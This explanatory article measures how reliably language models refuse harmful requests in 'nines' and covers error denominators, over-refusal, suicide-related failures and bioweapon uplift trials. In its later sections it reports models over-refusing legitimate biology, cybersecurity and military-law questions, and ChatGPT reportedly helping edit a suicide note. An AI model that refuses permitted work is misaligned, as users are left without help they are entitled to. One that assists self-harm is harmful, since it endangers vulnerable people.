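# How Reliably Language Models Refuse Harmful Requests: Three Nines and Five Nines in Practice

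## What do "three nines" and "five nines" mean?

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Companies train these models to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help making a weapon, and the models usually do. Failures to refuse are rare, and engineers have long measured rare failures in nines. A telephone exchange that works 99.9% of the time has three nines of reliability, and one that works 99.999% of the time has five. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), a paper on testing models that almost never fail, applies this unit to language models, and its opening example is the refusal of harmful requests.

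### The unit

Informally, one counts the nines at the front of the success rate. A formula covers the cases in between:

nines = −log₁₀(failure rate)

The number of nines is the negative base-10 logarithm of the failure rate. A 99% success rate leaves a failure rate of 0.01, or 10⁻², which is two nines. A 99.999% success rate leaves 0.00001, or 10⁻⁵, which is five nines. At 99.5%, the failure rate is 0.005, which is about 2.3 nines. Everyday usage is looser. *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, calls 99.95% "three and a half nines", though the formula gives 3.3. Each additional nine requires a tenfold cut in the failure rate, so halving it adds only 0.3 of a nine.

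The mathematician Terence Tao (2021), in *Nines of safety*, proposed the same unit for everyday risks such as death, accident or illness. He objected that percentages misrepresent the differences between risks. Success rates of 98% and 99% look nearly the same, but 98% means twice as many failures. Rates of 50% and 51% look equally close, and their risks hardly differ. On Tao's scale, the first gap is 0.3 nines and the second is 0.01. He rounded to a tenth of a nine because most real probabilities aren't known more precisely than that.

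Tao also warned that a number of nines holds only for a stated exposure, meaning a given number of people over a given time. If each day's risk is independent, going from a daily to a yearly figure subtracts 2.6 nines, so an activity with five nines of safety per day has only about 2.4 per year. A claim of "five nines" is therefore incomplete unless it states the exposure.

### Telephone exchanges and the two-hour target

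Bell's engineers measured reliability in time. In the early 1960s, Bell Laboratories developed the No. 1 ESS, a telephone exchange controlled by a single central computer. In older electromechanical exchanges, several control units shared the work, so losing one only slowed service. With a single processor, one fault could cut off an office of up to 65,000 lines. Downing, Nowak and Tuomenoksa, writing in the Bell System Technical Journal (1964), gave the target as at most two hours of down time over the exchange's forty-year life and at most 0.02% of calls handled incorrectly.

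Two hours of downtime in forty years (about 350,400 hours) is a failure rate of 5.7 × 10⁻⁶, or 5.2 nines, and comes to three minutes a year. The exchange had a much looser target for calls it got wrong while it was running, at 0.02%, or 3.7 nines. *Fault-Tolerant Design of Local ESS Processors* (Toy, 1978), a later Bell account, gives the call target as 0.01%, but cites the 1964 article, which has 0.02%.

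To see how anyone could hope to reach 5.2 nines with 1960s transistors, one needs the formula for availability, the share of time for which a service works:

availability = mean time between failures ÷ (mean time between failures + mean time to repair)

Bell's engineers assumed that a repair would take two hours, and calculated that the central control needed to run for 1,200 hours between failures, not counting repair time. One such machine would be available 1,200 ÷ 1,202, or 99.83%, of the time. That is 2.8 nines, or nearly 15 hours of downtime a year. Bell installed two machines. If they fail independently, the chance that both are down at any moment is (2 ÷ 1,202)², or 2.8 × 10⁻⁶. Over forty years this adds up to about one hour, which is how much of the two hours of total downtime the engineers had allotted to the central control.

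In practice, Toy reported, hardware accounted for only 20% of the processors' down time. Software errors caused 15% and human mistakes about 30%. In one example, a repairman removes a circuit pack from the working processor while repairing the spare. The largest share, 35%, came from faulty recovery, including cases where the exchange's own checks missed a fault and the exchange stayed impaired until somebody noticed.

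Telephone companies came to call equipment of this class "carrier-grade", a loose label that usually implies at least five nines, and cloud computing companies adopted the same vocabulary. According to *The Calculus of Service Availability*, an article by Google engineers, most Google services aim for 99.99% availability, and some global cloud services have an internal target of 99.999%. The yearly downtime allowances below come from Google's *Availability Table*.

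| Success rate | Nines | Failure rate | Downtime allowed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 | 1 in 100 | 3.65 days |
| 99.5% | 2.3 | 1 in 200 | 1.83 days |
| 99.9% | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 8.76 hours |
| 99.99% | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 52.6 minutes |
| 99.999% | 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 5.26 minutes |

### From minutes to requests

Minutes of downtime are a good measure for a single exchange in one building but a poor one for a worldwide web service, because some part of the service is nearly always up. Google's *Embracing Risk*, another chapter of the handbook, therefore counts requests. A system with a target of 99.99% that receives 2.5 million requests in a day can fail up to 250 of them and still meet the target. Language models should also be measured by request, as the share of harmful requests they handle safely, since it makes little sense to ask for how many minutes a year a model was safe.

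Counting requests also lets engineers set an error budget, which is one minus the target. A service with a target of 99.999% over a quarter has a budget of 0.001% of its requests, and a fault that makes 0.0002% of them fail uses up a fifth of it. Developers may release new features until the budget runs out, and then only urgent fixes until the service is back within its target.

This reflects the view that perfect reliability is not worth the money. Google's engineers say that each improvement in reliability may cost a hundred times as much as the previous one, and that someone whose phone works 99% of the time cannot tell a service with four nines from one with five. In their example, a service with $1 million in revenue gains $900 by moving from three nines to four, so the improvement is not worth making if it costs more than that.

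The same engineers recognize limits to this argument. *The Calculus of Service Availability* exempts antilock brakes and pacemakers from it. *Embracing Risk* compares two faults in an app that stores contacts. In one, profile pictures fail to load. In the other, a user sees a stranger's private contacts, and it may be right to take the whole service down until the fault is fixed. An error budget is unsuitable for the second kind of fault because it treats all failed requests much the same. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI, where frequent harmless errors can make a model unreliable without making it unsafe. A harmful answer is more like the leaked contacts than the missing pictures.

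### How a deployed model handles a harmful request

Developers start from a written policy. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), for example, describes how the company wants its models to behave, and one of its stated goals is to prevent serious harm to users and others. Safety training then pushes the model towards the policy. In outline, people or other models rate sample answers to risky requests, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the better-rated kind of answer more likely. This gives the model a strong tendency to follow the policy but does not guarantee that it will. The model does not check requests against a list of forbidden topics, and because most chatbots choose their words with some randomness, the same request can get different answers.

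The system prompt, a block of instructions that a service's operator places before the user's first message, can measurably affect how well a model handles harmful requests. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its model Claude Opus 5 handled such requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the programming interface with no system prompt.

Many services add classifiers, which are separate programs that look for signs of misuse and can stop the main model from answering. According to Anthropic, as quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, when the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 detect a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another on its answers), an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, replies instead and the user gets a notice. Refusals can therefore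 look different to users. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety test for models that handle images as well as text, separates system-level refusals, where the service blocks the request and returns an error or nothing, from model-level refusals, where the model declines in its own words.

Outright refusal is also only one acceptable outcome. If a user asks how burglars defeat a certain lock, a model might decline, or it might explain what makes a lock hard to defeat and how to choose a better one. Models differ in how often they do each. On the *UniSAFE* tests, GPT-5 produced harmless results more often than Gemini 2.5, but most of GPT-5's harmless results were refusals.

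### Two ways to be wrong

A model can make two errors when deciding whether to refuse a request. A refusal failure is a response that gives harmful help, and an over-refusal is a refusal of a legitimate request. Identifying either error takes judgement, and researchers do not all label responses by the same rules.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) includes the instructions for its automatic grader, a model that labels other models' answers. A response that offers only a safe alternative counts as a refusal, but one that answers part of the request, or declines and then supplies something useful anyway, does not. Garbled or irrelevant text also counts as non-refusal unless it clearly declines, even though it may be useless for doing harm. A refusal rate measured this way is therefore a rough guide to how often a model does harm. The harmless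 response rate, the share of harmful test requests on which the model did not help with the harm, is a closer measure.

On the other side, *HealMed* (2026), a medical test in nine languages, counted a refusal only when the model explicitly declined and offered nothing of substance. GPT-4o did so on 0.44% of 3,600 open-ended questions, GPT-5.4 on 0.06% and o4-mini on 0.03%. These rates work out to 16, two and one refusals, or 2.4, 3.3 and 3.6 nines. Swahili and Zulu questions drew 14 of GPT-4o's 16 refusals, a concentration that an average over all languages hides. GPT-5.4 and o4-mini differ by only one refusal, which is too little to justify preferring either.

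### An alarm that must go off

A harmful answer is harder to detect than the outages that "nines" measure in service availability, and it cannot be undone. Users notice an outage within minutes and complain, and engineers restore the service. A person who wanted harmful help and got it has no reason to complain, so the answer may go unnoticed among millions of conversations. Even if the company finds it later, it cannot take the information back, so the repair time in the availability formula has no equivalent. Developers can only correct the model's future behaviour. Anthropic, for example, found weaknesses in how Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 dealt with conversations about suicide and self-harm, and largely corrected them by changing the claude.ai system prompt, which helped only later users.

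Refusal is more like a smoke alarm, or a valve that shuts down a chemical process when the pressure gets too high. These devices are idle most of the time but have to work when they are needed. Engineers call it a failure on demand when they don't, and in fields such as process safety and aviation they set numerical limits on such failures. Failing to refuse a harmful request is a failure on demand, and refusing a harmless one is a false alarm. The comparison is imperfect because some users deliberately look for harmful requests that the model won't refuse.

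A safeguard's failure rate should be measured against harmful requests, just as a smoke alarm's should be measured against fires rather than all days. Suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and gives harmful help on ten. Dividing those ten failures by all requests gives ten in a million, or five nines. Dividing them by the harmful requests gives 1%, or two nines, and only this second figure measures how well the safeguard works. Over-refusal should be measured against legitimate requests, and the rate again can depend heavily on which requests are counted. Anthropic's early data showed that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never triggered the switch to the older model, but according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI saw Fable 5 refuse almost 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. The two figures are compatible because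 most people's sessions don't involve either subject.

Making a model refuse more harmful requests can also make it refuse more harmless ones, which is called over-refusal. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that on cybersecurity tests in its programming tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. For Fable 5.1, which is stronger at cybersecurity, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless work. The two errors do not always trade off, however. Opus 5 combined high harmless response rates with one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. A refusal rate quoted without an over-refusal rate is easy to inflate, because a model that declined every request would have infinitely many nines.

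False alarms can also do harm. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), which tests models on questions of military law and conduct, recorded few refusals. Qwen 3 Next 80B, for instance, declined 9 questions, or 1.7%. But the refusals tended to fall on high-stakes questions, such as when rules of engagement permit force or how to treat detainees, where someone following the rules would most need an answer.

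## How many harmful answers does a given failure rate produce?

Out of one million harmful requests, a model with three nines of reliability answers about 1,000, and a model with five nines answers about 10. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* uses this comparison to show why very rare failures are worth measuring. It calls the gap an order of magnitude, but the gap is actually two orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100.

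### The formula

To get from a failure rate to a number of harmful answers, one needs to know how many harmful requests arrive:

expected failures = requests × harmful share × failure rate

Suppose an assistant handles one billion requests a day and 0.1% of them, or one million, are harmful. At three nines, it gives 1,000 harmful answers a day, or 365,000 a year. At five nines, it gives 10 a day, or 3,650 a year. These totals count all failures equally, whether trivial or disastrous.

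This calculation needs the failure rate on the harmful requests that users actually send, and a model may refuse some of these much more reliably than others. Suppose 99% of the million harmful requests are easy, and the model refuses these with five nines of reliability but fails on 1% of the rest. The 990,000 easy requests produce about 10 failures and the 10,000 hard ones produce 100. Overall the model has just under four nines, and about 90% of its failures come from the hard 1% of requests. An estimate based only on easy requests would be about 10 failures a day, when the actual number is about 110.

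### Harmful requests or all requests?

The failure rates in the example above are shares of harmful requests. If the same company measured them as shares of all its traffic, three nines would allow one million failures a day and five nines would allow 10,000.

| Reliability | Failures a day, if measured over harmful requests | Failures a day, if measured over all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Three nines | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
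| Five nines | 10 | 10,000 |

One million is also the total number of harmful requests the assistant receives. A model with no safety training that helped with every request would therefore still have three nines over all requests.

The conversion between the two measures is simple:

nines over all requests = nines over harmful requests − log₁₀(harmful share)

The second term adds three nines when 0.1% of requests are harmful and four when 0.01% are. A service can therefore improve its figure over all requests by attracting more harmless traffic, without changing its model.

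Published comparisons often don't specify the denominator. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* uses the refusal of harmful requests to introduce its figures of 1,000 and 10 failures, but then counts them "in millions of queries", which could mean harmful queries or all queries. On the paper's project page, Kim, Gu and colleagues equate a 99.9% benchmark score with 1,000 failures per million "real-world queries". That is reasonable for a maths benchmark, because the model can get any question wrong, but for refusals it would be right only if every real-world query were harmful. Readers of a claim that a model refuses with "five nines" need to know what the failures were divided by, because the choice of denominator changes the count a thousandfold in the example above.

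### The chance of at least one failure

For some uses the average matters less than whether a failure happens at all. If each harmful request has the same chance p of drawing a harmful answer, and the requests are independent, the model handles all n of them safely with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e⁻ⁿᵖ

The version on the right comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes how many rare events occur across many independent opportunities. It depends only on np, the expected number of failures. With a failure rate of one in 1,000 and 1,000 harmful requests, np is 1 and the chance of at least one failure is 63%. The exact formula gives the same figure to within 0.02 percentage points.

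The expected number of failures is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) consider a model that receives one million queries a day, each with at least a one-in-a-million probability of a harmful output. They rightly conclude that it would produce at least one harmful output a day on average. But their formula approximates 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of at least one failure in n queries that each fail with probability p, as np. Here np is 1, which would mean a failure is certain every day. The approximation works only when np is far below 1. If the probability is exactly one in a million, the chance of a failure on a given day is 63%. In a typical year, about 134 days would have no failures, another 134 would have one, and about 96 would have two or more.

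The first failure takes an average of 1/p harmful requests, which is 1,000 at three nines and 100,000 at five nines. How long that takes depends on the size of the service. The three service sizes below are assumptions, as is the 0.1% share of requests that are harmful.

| Service | Harmful requests a day | Average wait at three nines | Average wait at five nines | Chance of a failure within a year at five nines |
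|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital tool, 2,000 requests a day | 2 | 500 days | 137 years | 0.7% |
| Mid-sized product, 1 million requests a day | 1,000 | 1 day | 100 days | 97% |
| Global assistant, 1 billion requests a day | 1 million | 86 seconds | 2.4 hours | Over 99.9% |

At three nines, the hospital has a 52% chance of at least one failure within a year. At five nines, it will probably never have one. But if 1,000 hospitals of this size use the tool, they send it 2,000 harmful requests a day. Even at five nines, the company that sells the tool can then expect a failure every 50 days on average, or about seven a year, although each hospital could truthfully call its own risk negligible.

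The mid-sized product, which fails once every 100 days on average, has an even chance of failing at least once by day 69 and a 63% chance by day 100. The global assistant averages 10 failures a day at five nines, but chance alone would produce 15 or more on about one day in twelve, so one such day is weak evidence that the model has got worse.

All of these chances assume that failures are independent, but the formula for expected failures does not. Real failures may cluster, for instance when many users run into the same weakness. At five nines, the mid-sized product should expect 3.65 failures a year. If they always came in groups of ten, a group would occur only about once every three years, and the chance of any failure in a given year would drop from 97% to 31%. The long-run total would be the same, but more years would have no failures and some would have many more.

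### An estimate for ChatGPT

Published figures for ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, can replace some of these assumptions. The best figure for messages is from mid-2025. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that people were sending more than 2.5 billion messages a day, and that ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users in July 2025. This works out to about 3.6 messages a day for each weekly user.

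The number of users has since grown a good deal. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), published in August, put it at more than one billion. In early November, OpenAI's Adam Fry said it had grown from one billion to 1.2 billion in two months (Schwartz, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, 2026). Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026) gave about 1.2 billion weekly users in December.

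If each weekly user still sends 3.6 messages a day, 1.2 billion users send about 4.3 billion messages a day. The true number may well be higher. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start, though a large influx of new users would lower the average.

A comparison with Google also points to a higher number. Fry said that ChatGPT's search-like queries now equal roughly a fifth of Google's volume. TechRadar's *Google should be worried* gives a 2025 estimate of about 14 billion Google searches a day, and a fifth of that is 2.8 billion. Search-like queries would then make up two-thirds of the 4.3 billion messages, which seems a lot for a service that people also use heavily for writing and practical advice. The comparison is rough, because Google's volume may have changed since 2025 and,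 as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* pointed out, OpenAI has not explained how it compared the two services.

The harmful share is harder to estimate. OpenAI regularly publishes data on what people use ChatGPT for, but its *Signals individual data* (2026) sorts messages by topic and purpose, not by whether the model should have declined them. It also excludes business accounts and Codex, the company's coding tool. The table below therefore keeps the assumed share of 0.1% and adds shares of 0.01% and 1%. It counts each message as one request.

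| Assumed harmful share | Harmful requests a day | Failures a day at three nines | Failures a day at five nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 430,000 | 430 | 4.3 |
| 0.1% | 4.3 million | 4,300 | 43 |
| 1% | 43 million | 43,000 | 430 |

In the middle row, a model with five nines still gives nearly 16,000 harmful answers a year. It would need 6.6 nines to average one a day, and 9.2 to average one a year. These figures illustrate scale and don't estimate how often ChatGPT really fails, because the failure rates are hypothetical too.

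The share of messages that are harmful is the least certain number in the calculation. Using the mid-2025 total of 2.5 billion messages instead of 4.3 billion would lower every count by about 40%, the same effect as adding a quarter of a nine of reliability. A tenfold error in the harmful share would change the counts as much as a whole nine. A company that wants to know how many harmful answers its model gives therefore has as much reason to measure how often users make harmful requests as how the model responds to them.

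These volumes are far larger than any ordinary test. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* points out that developers might test a model on thousands of examples and then deploy it to answer billions of queries a day. A model with five nines has only a 5% chance of failing even once on a test of 5,000 harmful requests, but at the volume in the middle row of the table, it fails about every half hour.

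### Requests, conversations, users and agent tasks

The number of harmful answers also depends on the unit counted. For example, OpenAI's comparison of ChatGPT's search volume with Google's counts each question that sends ChatGPT to the web (Southern, 2026, *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*). Someone who asks three such questions in one conversation adds three to the total. Similarly, a company could report the share of requests that produced a harmful answer, the share of conversations that contained one, or the share of users who received one.

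The next table takes one million harmful requests and groups them in four ways. The group sizes are assumptions, and failures are independent.

| Unit | Number of units | Units with at least one failure at three nines | As a share | Share at five nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Conversation with 5 harmful requests | 200,000 | 998 | 0.5% | 0.005% |
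| User who sends 100 in a year | 10,000 | 952 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| Agent task with 200 harmful steps | 5,000 | 907 | 18% | 0.2% |

At three nines, the model produces 1,000 harmful answers in every row. The number of affected units falls slightly because some units contain more than one failure, but the share of units affected rises steeply because there are fewer units in total. As with Tao's conversion from daily to yearly risk, a unit with k harmful requests has about log₁₀(k) fewer nines than a single request, as long as failures are rare. Five nines per request is therefore 4.3 nines per conversation, 3 per user and 2.7 per agent task.

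Failures within the same conversation are the least likely to be independent, because a model reads its own earlier answers before it writes the next one. If every conversation with one harmful answer has five, the 1,000 failures fall in only 200 conversations, or 0.1% of them. A company that counted failed conversations would then report a fifth as many failures as one that counted failed requests, for the same text.

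The failure rate per user also depends on which users are counted. The 10,000 people in the table all send harmful requests, and at three nines, 952 of them, nearly one in ten, get harmful help within the year. If the service has 10 million users in total, those 952 people are about 0.01% of them, and the company can report four nines per user. That figure measures how common such cases are among all users, not how likely a person looking for harmful help is to get it.

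An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, such as reading files, searching the web and running commands. The 18% in the table is for an extreme case in which all 200 steps contain something the model should decline. If only two of the 200 do, the chance of a failure at three nines is 0.2%. A longer task is therefore riskier only if it contains more harmful requests.

Some harmful tasks require the model's help at every stage, so a single refusal stops the work. If a task has three stages and the model's failures are independent, three nines at each stage gives nine nines for the whole task. But a model that has helped with the first stage may be more likely to help with the second, and if the stages always succeed or fail together, the task has only three nines. Developers have to test whole tasks to find where the real figure lies between three and nine, because it can't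 be determined from the failure rate per stage.

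## Why do rare refusal failures matter in safety-critical uses?

A count of failures gives a rude limerick the same weight as advice on poisoning someone. To compare the two, one has to estimate what follows from each:

expected harm = failures × chance that a failure leads to harm × severity

The middle term should include only harm that would not have happened without the model's help. If a fraudster would have written the same email unaided, the model's answer made no difference. The three terms vary greatly between kinds of request, so one has to multiply them separately for each kind and then add the results.

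All the numbers in the next table are invented. A death counts as 10,000 points, and the weapon in the last row would kill 100,000 people.

| Kind of failure | Failures a year | Chance of harm | Severity in points | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a petty scam | 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Encouragement of self-harm | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Help with a weapon of mass destruction | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 billion | 100,000 |

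The weapon row accounts for one of the roughly 101,000 failures but 90% of the expected harm. A developer who cut scam failures tenfold would add almost a full nine to overall reliability but lower the expected harm by less than 1%.

These results depend heavily on the middle term, the chance that a failure leads to harm. If that chance is one in a million for a weapon failure instead of one in 10,000, the expected harm from weapon failures drops to 1,000 points, and self-harm makes up more than 80% of the total. Experience does little to show which figure is right. Even at one in 10,000, a company with one weapon failure a year would go 10,000 years on average before one led to disaster. In a typical year, its incident reports would include a thousand scams, perhaps one death, and no harm from weapons.

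### People in suicidal crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (August 2026) used the first estimate to calculate that this would be over 1.35 million people a week if ChatGPT has 900 million users. With 1.2 billion users, it would be 1.8 million. The second estimate, applied to 4.3 billion messages a day, gives about 2.2 million messages. OpenAI cautioned that these conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change materially.

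Many of these messages may not be harmful requests, because people can express despair without asking for anything dangerous. A model can fail these people by giving instructions for self-harm, missing signs of despair, or agreeing that things are hopeless. A model that ended every such conversation would have no refusal failures but might leave someone without help. OpenAI therefore checks whether responses fully comply with its written description of good behaviour, which is a broader standard than refusal.

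On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI's automatic graders scored an updated GPT-5 as 91% compliant, or about one nine, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to draw bad responses, and it warned that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The remaining 9% therefore can't be used to estimate how many of the 2.2 million daily messages ChatGPT mishandles.

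For real traffic, OpenAI reported only that responses about suicide and self-harm that fell short of the standard had become about 65% less common, an improvement of just under half a nine. It did not give the starting rate, so outsiders can't work out how many nines the model now has. About 2,200 replies a day would fall short at three nines, and about 22 at five nines.

Even those figures depend on people agreeing about what counts as a failure. Clinicians who rated the models' responses in serious mental health situations agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. A claim of five nines would mean little in cases where experts disagree on roughly a quarter of the responses.

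Long conversations make the problem worse. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that safeguards could break down in them, and that its classifiers had let some content through by rating it as less severe than it was. By October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a new set of long conversations, also chosen for being difficult. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced further changes to help ChatGPT detect risk that builds up gradually.

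Sophie Rottenberg's case shows how hard it can be to define a good response. Rottenberg, who was 29, died by suicide in February 2025. According to NPR, she had told ChatGPT about struggles whose depth she hid from her parents, her best friend and her therapist. The friend later found nearly 1,800 pages of these conversations. ChatGPT did recommend the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that people who intend to die need to be connected to a trained human. A grader that checked only for a hotline number would have passed replies that, in Wilcox's view, were not enough.

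Giacomazzo reports in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* that Rottenberg's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, also says ChatGPT helped edit her daughter's suicide note. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has responded to such criticism by saying that the company relies on expert guidance and that experts are unsure how best to handle these crises. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that the company trains ChatGPT to recognise indirect warning signs, refuse harmful information and direct people to crisis services or someone they trust.

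### Human review and alerts to parents

Human reviewers would have difficulty catching what a model misses because crisis messages are so rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of crisis messages and wrongly flags 1% of all others. Out of a million messages, 500 are crisis messages, and the detector flags 450 of them along with almost 10,000 harmless ones. Only about one flag in 23 is correct. At 4.3 billion messages a day, the detector would flag about 45 million. Reviewers would have to concentrate on the most alarming ones, and a detector set to flag fewer messages would miss more people in danger.

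Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that must review millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the company's investigators at an earlier stage searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress. A low number of known failures from that time would therefore be weak evidence that there were few.

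OpenAI added parental controls for teenagers in September 2025. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported "encouraging engagement from families" and announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact. But in October 2026 Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, wrote that the guardrails were not working as OpenAI had promised. The same month, Chakarian, in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covered a report that the safeguards had not alerted the parents of suicidal teenagers.

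A missing alert is a failure on demand. Tests like these can show that a safeguard fails in situations where a family might rely on it, but estimating how often it fails also requires knowing how closely the testers' conversations resemble those of real teenagers.

### Lawsuits and investigations

Some bereaved families have sued, though Rottenberg's parents decided not to. The claims in these suits are allegations, not findings. Matthew and Maria Raine filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their son Adam. They say ChatGPT served as his "suicide coach", according to PolitiFact. Seven other parties sued OpenAI that November, with claims including wrongful death and negligence. All the cases were still under way when PolitiFact described them. NPR reported that by August 2026 many AI companies faced suits from families who claim that chatbots led to or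 supported a relative's suicide.

OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) promised that the company would start with the facts and make its case respectfully. By mid-June 2026, several US states had subpoenaed OpenAI over the safety of its users, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). OpenAI said that it took the concerns of the attorneys general seriously, would respond "constructively" and already had measures in place to protect customers. A subpoena is a demand for information and does not establish wrongdoing, but it could reveal figures that the public lacks, such as how often replies to suicidal users fell short before and after the 2025 update.

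### Help with biological or chemical weapons

For weapons, the harm could be enormous, and the chance that a refusal failure leads to it is very hard to estimate. That chance depends partly on whether a model's help enables beginners to do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't. OpenAI's o3 model had given some reason to expect that it would, by outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. An organiser of a later laboratory trial recalled this result in a post for METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models.

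*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes that trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that mimic the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and no human guidance. The organisers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial tested what novices can do with models that lack at least that protection.

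Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core tasks, which is not a significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), but that gap could also be due to chance. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

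Suppose a novice has a one-in-1,000 chance of succeeding with a dangerous project alone. If AI multiplies that chance by 1.4, it adds 0.4 in 1,000. At the top of the trial's range it adds 1.6 in 1,000, and at the bottom it makes success less likely. The trial therefore suggests that AI adds fairly little to the chance of success, but expected harm could still be large if the consequences are severe enough.

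The trial was also too small to rule out a substantial effect. With so few successes, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) to forecast the results. They forecast success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, far above what either group achieved. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as an estimate of worst-case risk.

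In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalyzed the participants' conversations and notebooks and suggest that the models' mistakes partly explain the result. In one task, participants had to choose DNA fragments on a computer before joining them in the laboratory. The original analysis found that 56 people in the AI group requested the right materials and 12 finished the task, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. But many had also requested wrong fragments and then used them. Only 29 people used both the right fragments and the right method, so the success rate at the laboratory step could have been as high as 41% instead of 21%. Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants.

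AI helped much more on tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. How much this matters depends on how hard the laboratory work is. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection. According to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that models had improved on biology questions but still struggled to design plasmids (small loops of DNA) from start to finish.

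Together, these results make the trial's finding only mildly reassuring about current models. The trial is still better evidence of what beginners can do with their hands than a written test would be, but repeating it with 2026 models would be more useful than arguing further about the old ones.

One finished weapon of this kind would be enough to do the harm, but it is less clear that one answer would be. Participants in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 850 each over the trial. Someone working on a weapon might also need hundreds of answers, most of them to questions that look like ordinary biology and that a model should not refuse. Refusals can stop the project only at the few requests that reveal its purpose. The first failure on those requests matters most, because a second copy of the same instructions adds little. With 1,000 such requests a year, the chance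 of at least one failure is 63% at three nines and 1% at five.

Anthropic's experience suggests that people do try to hide their purpose. In September 2026, the company reported five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Anthropic could not establish what the scientists intended, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, but it said they had worked to "obfuscate the purpose of their research" and it banned the accounts. These cases of possible misuse do not prove that weapons programmes existed.

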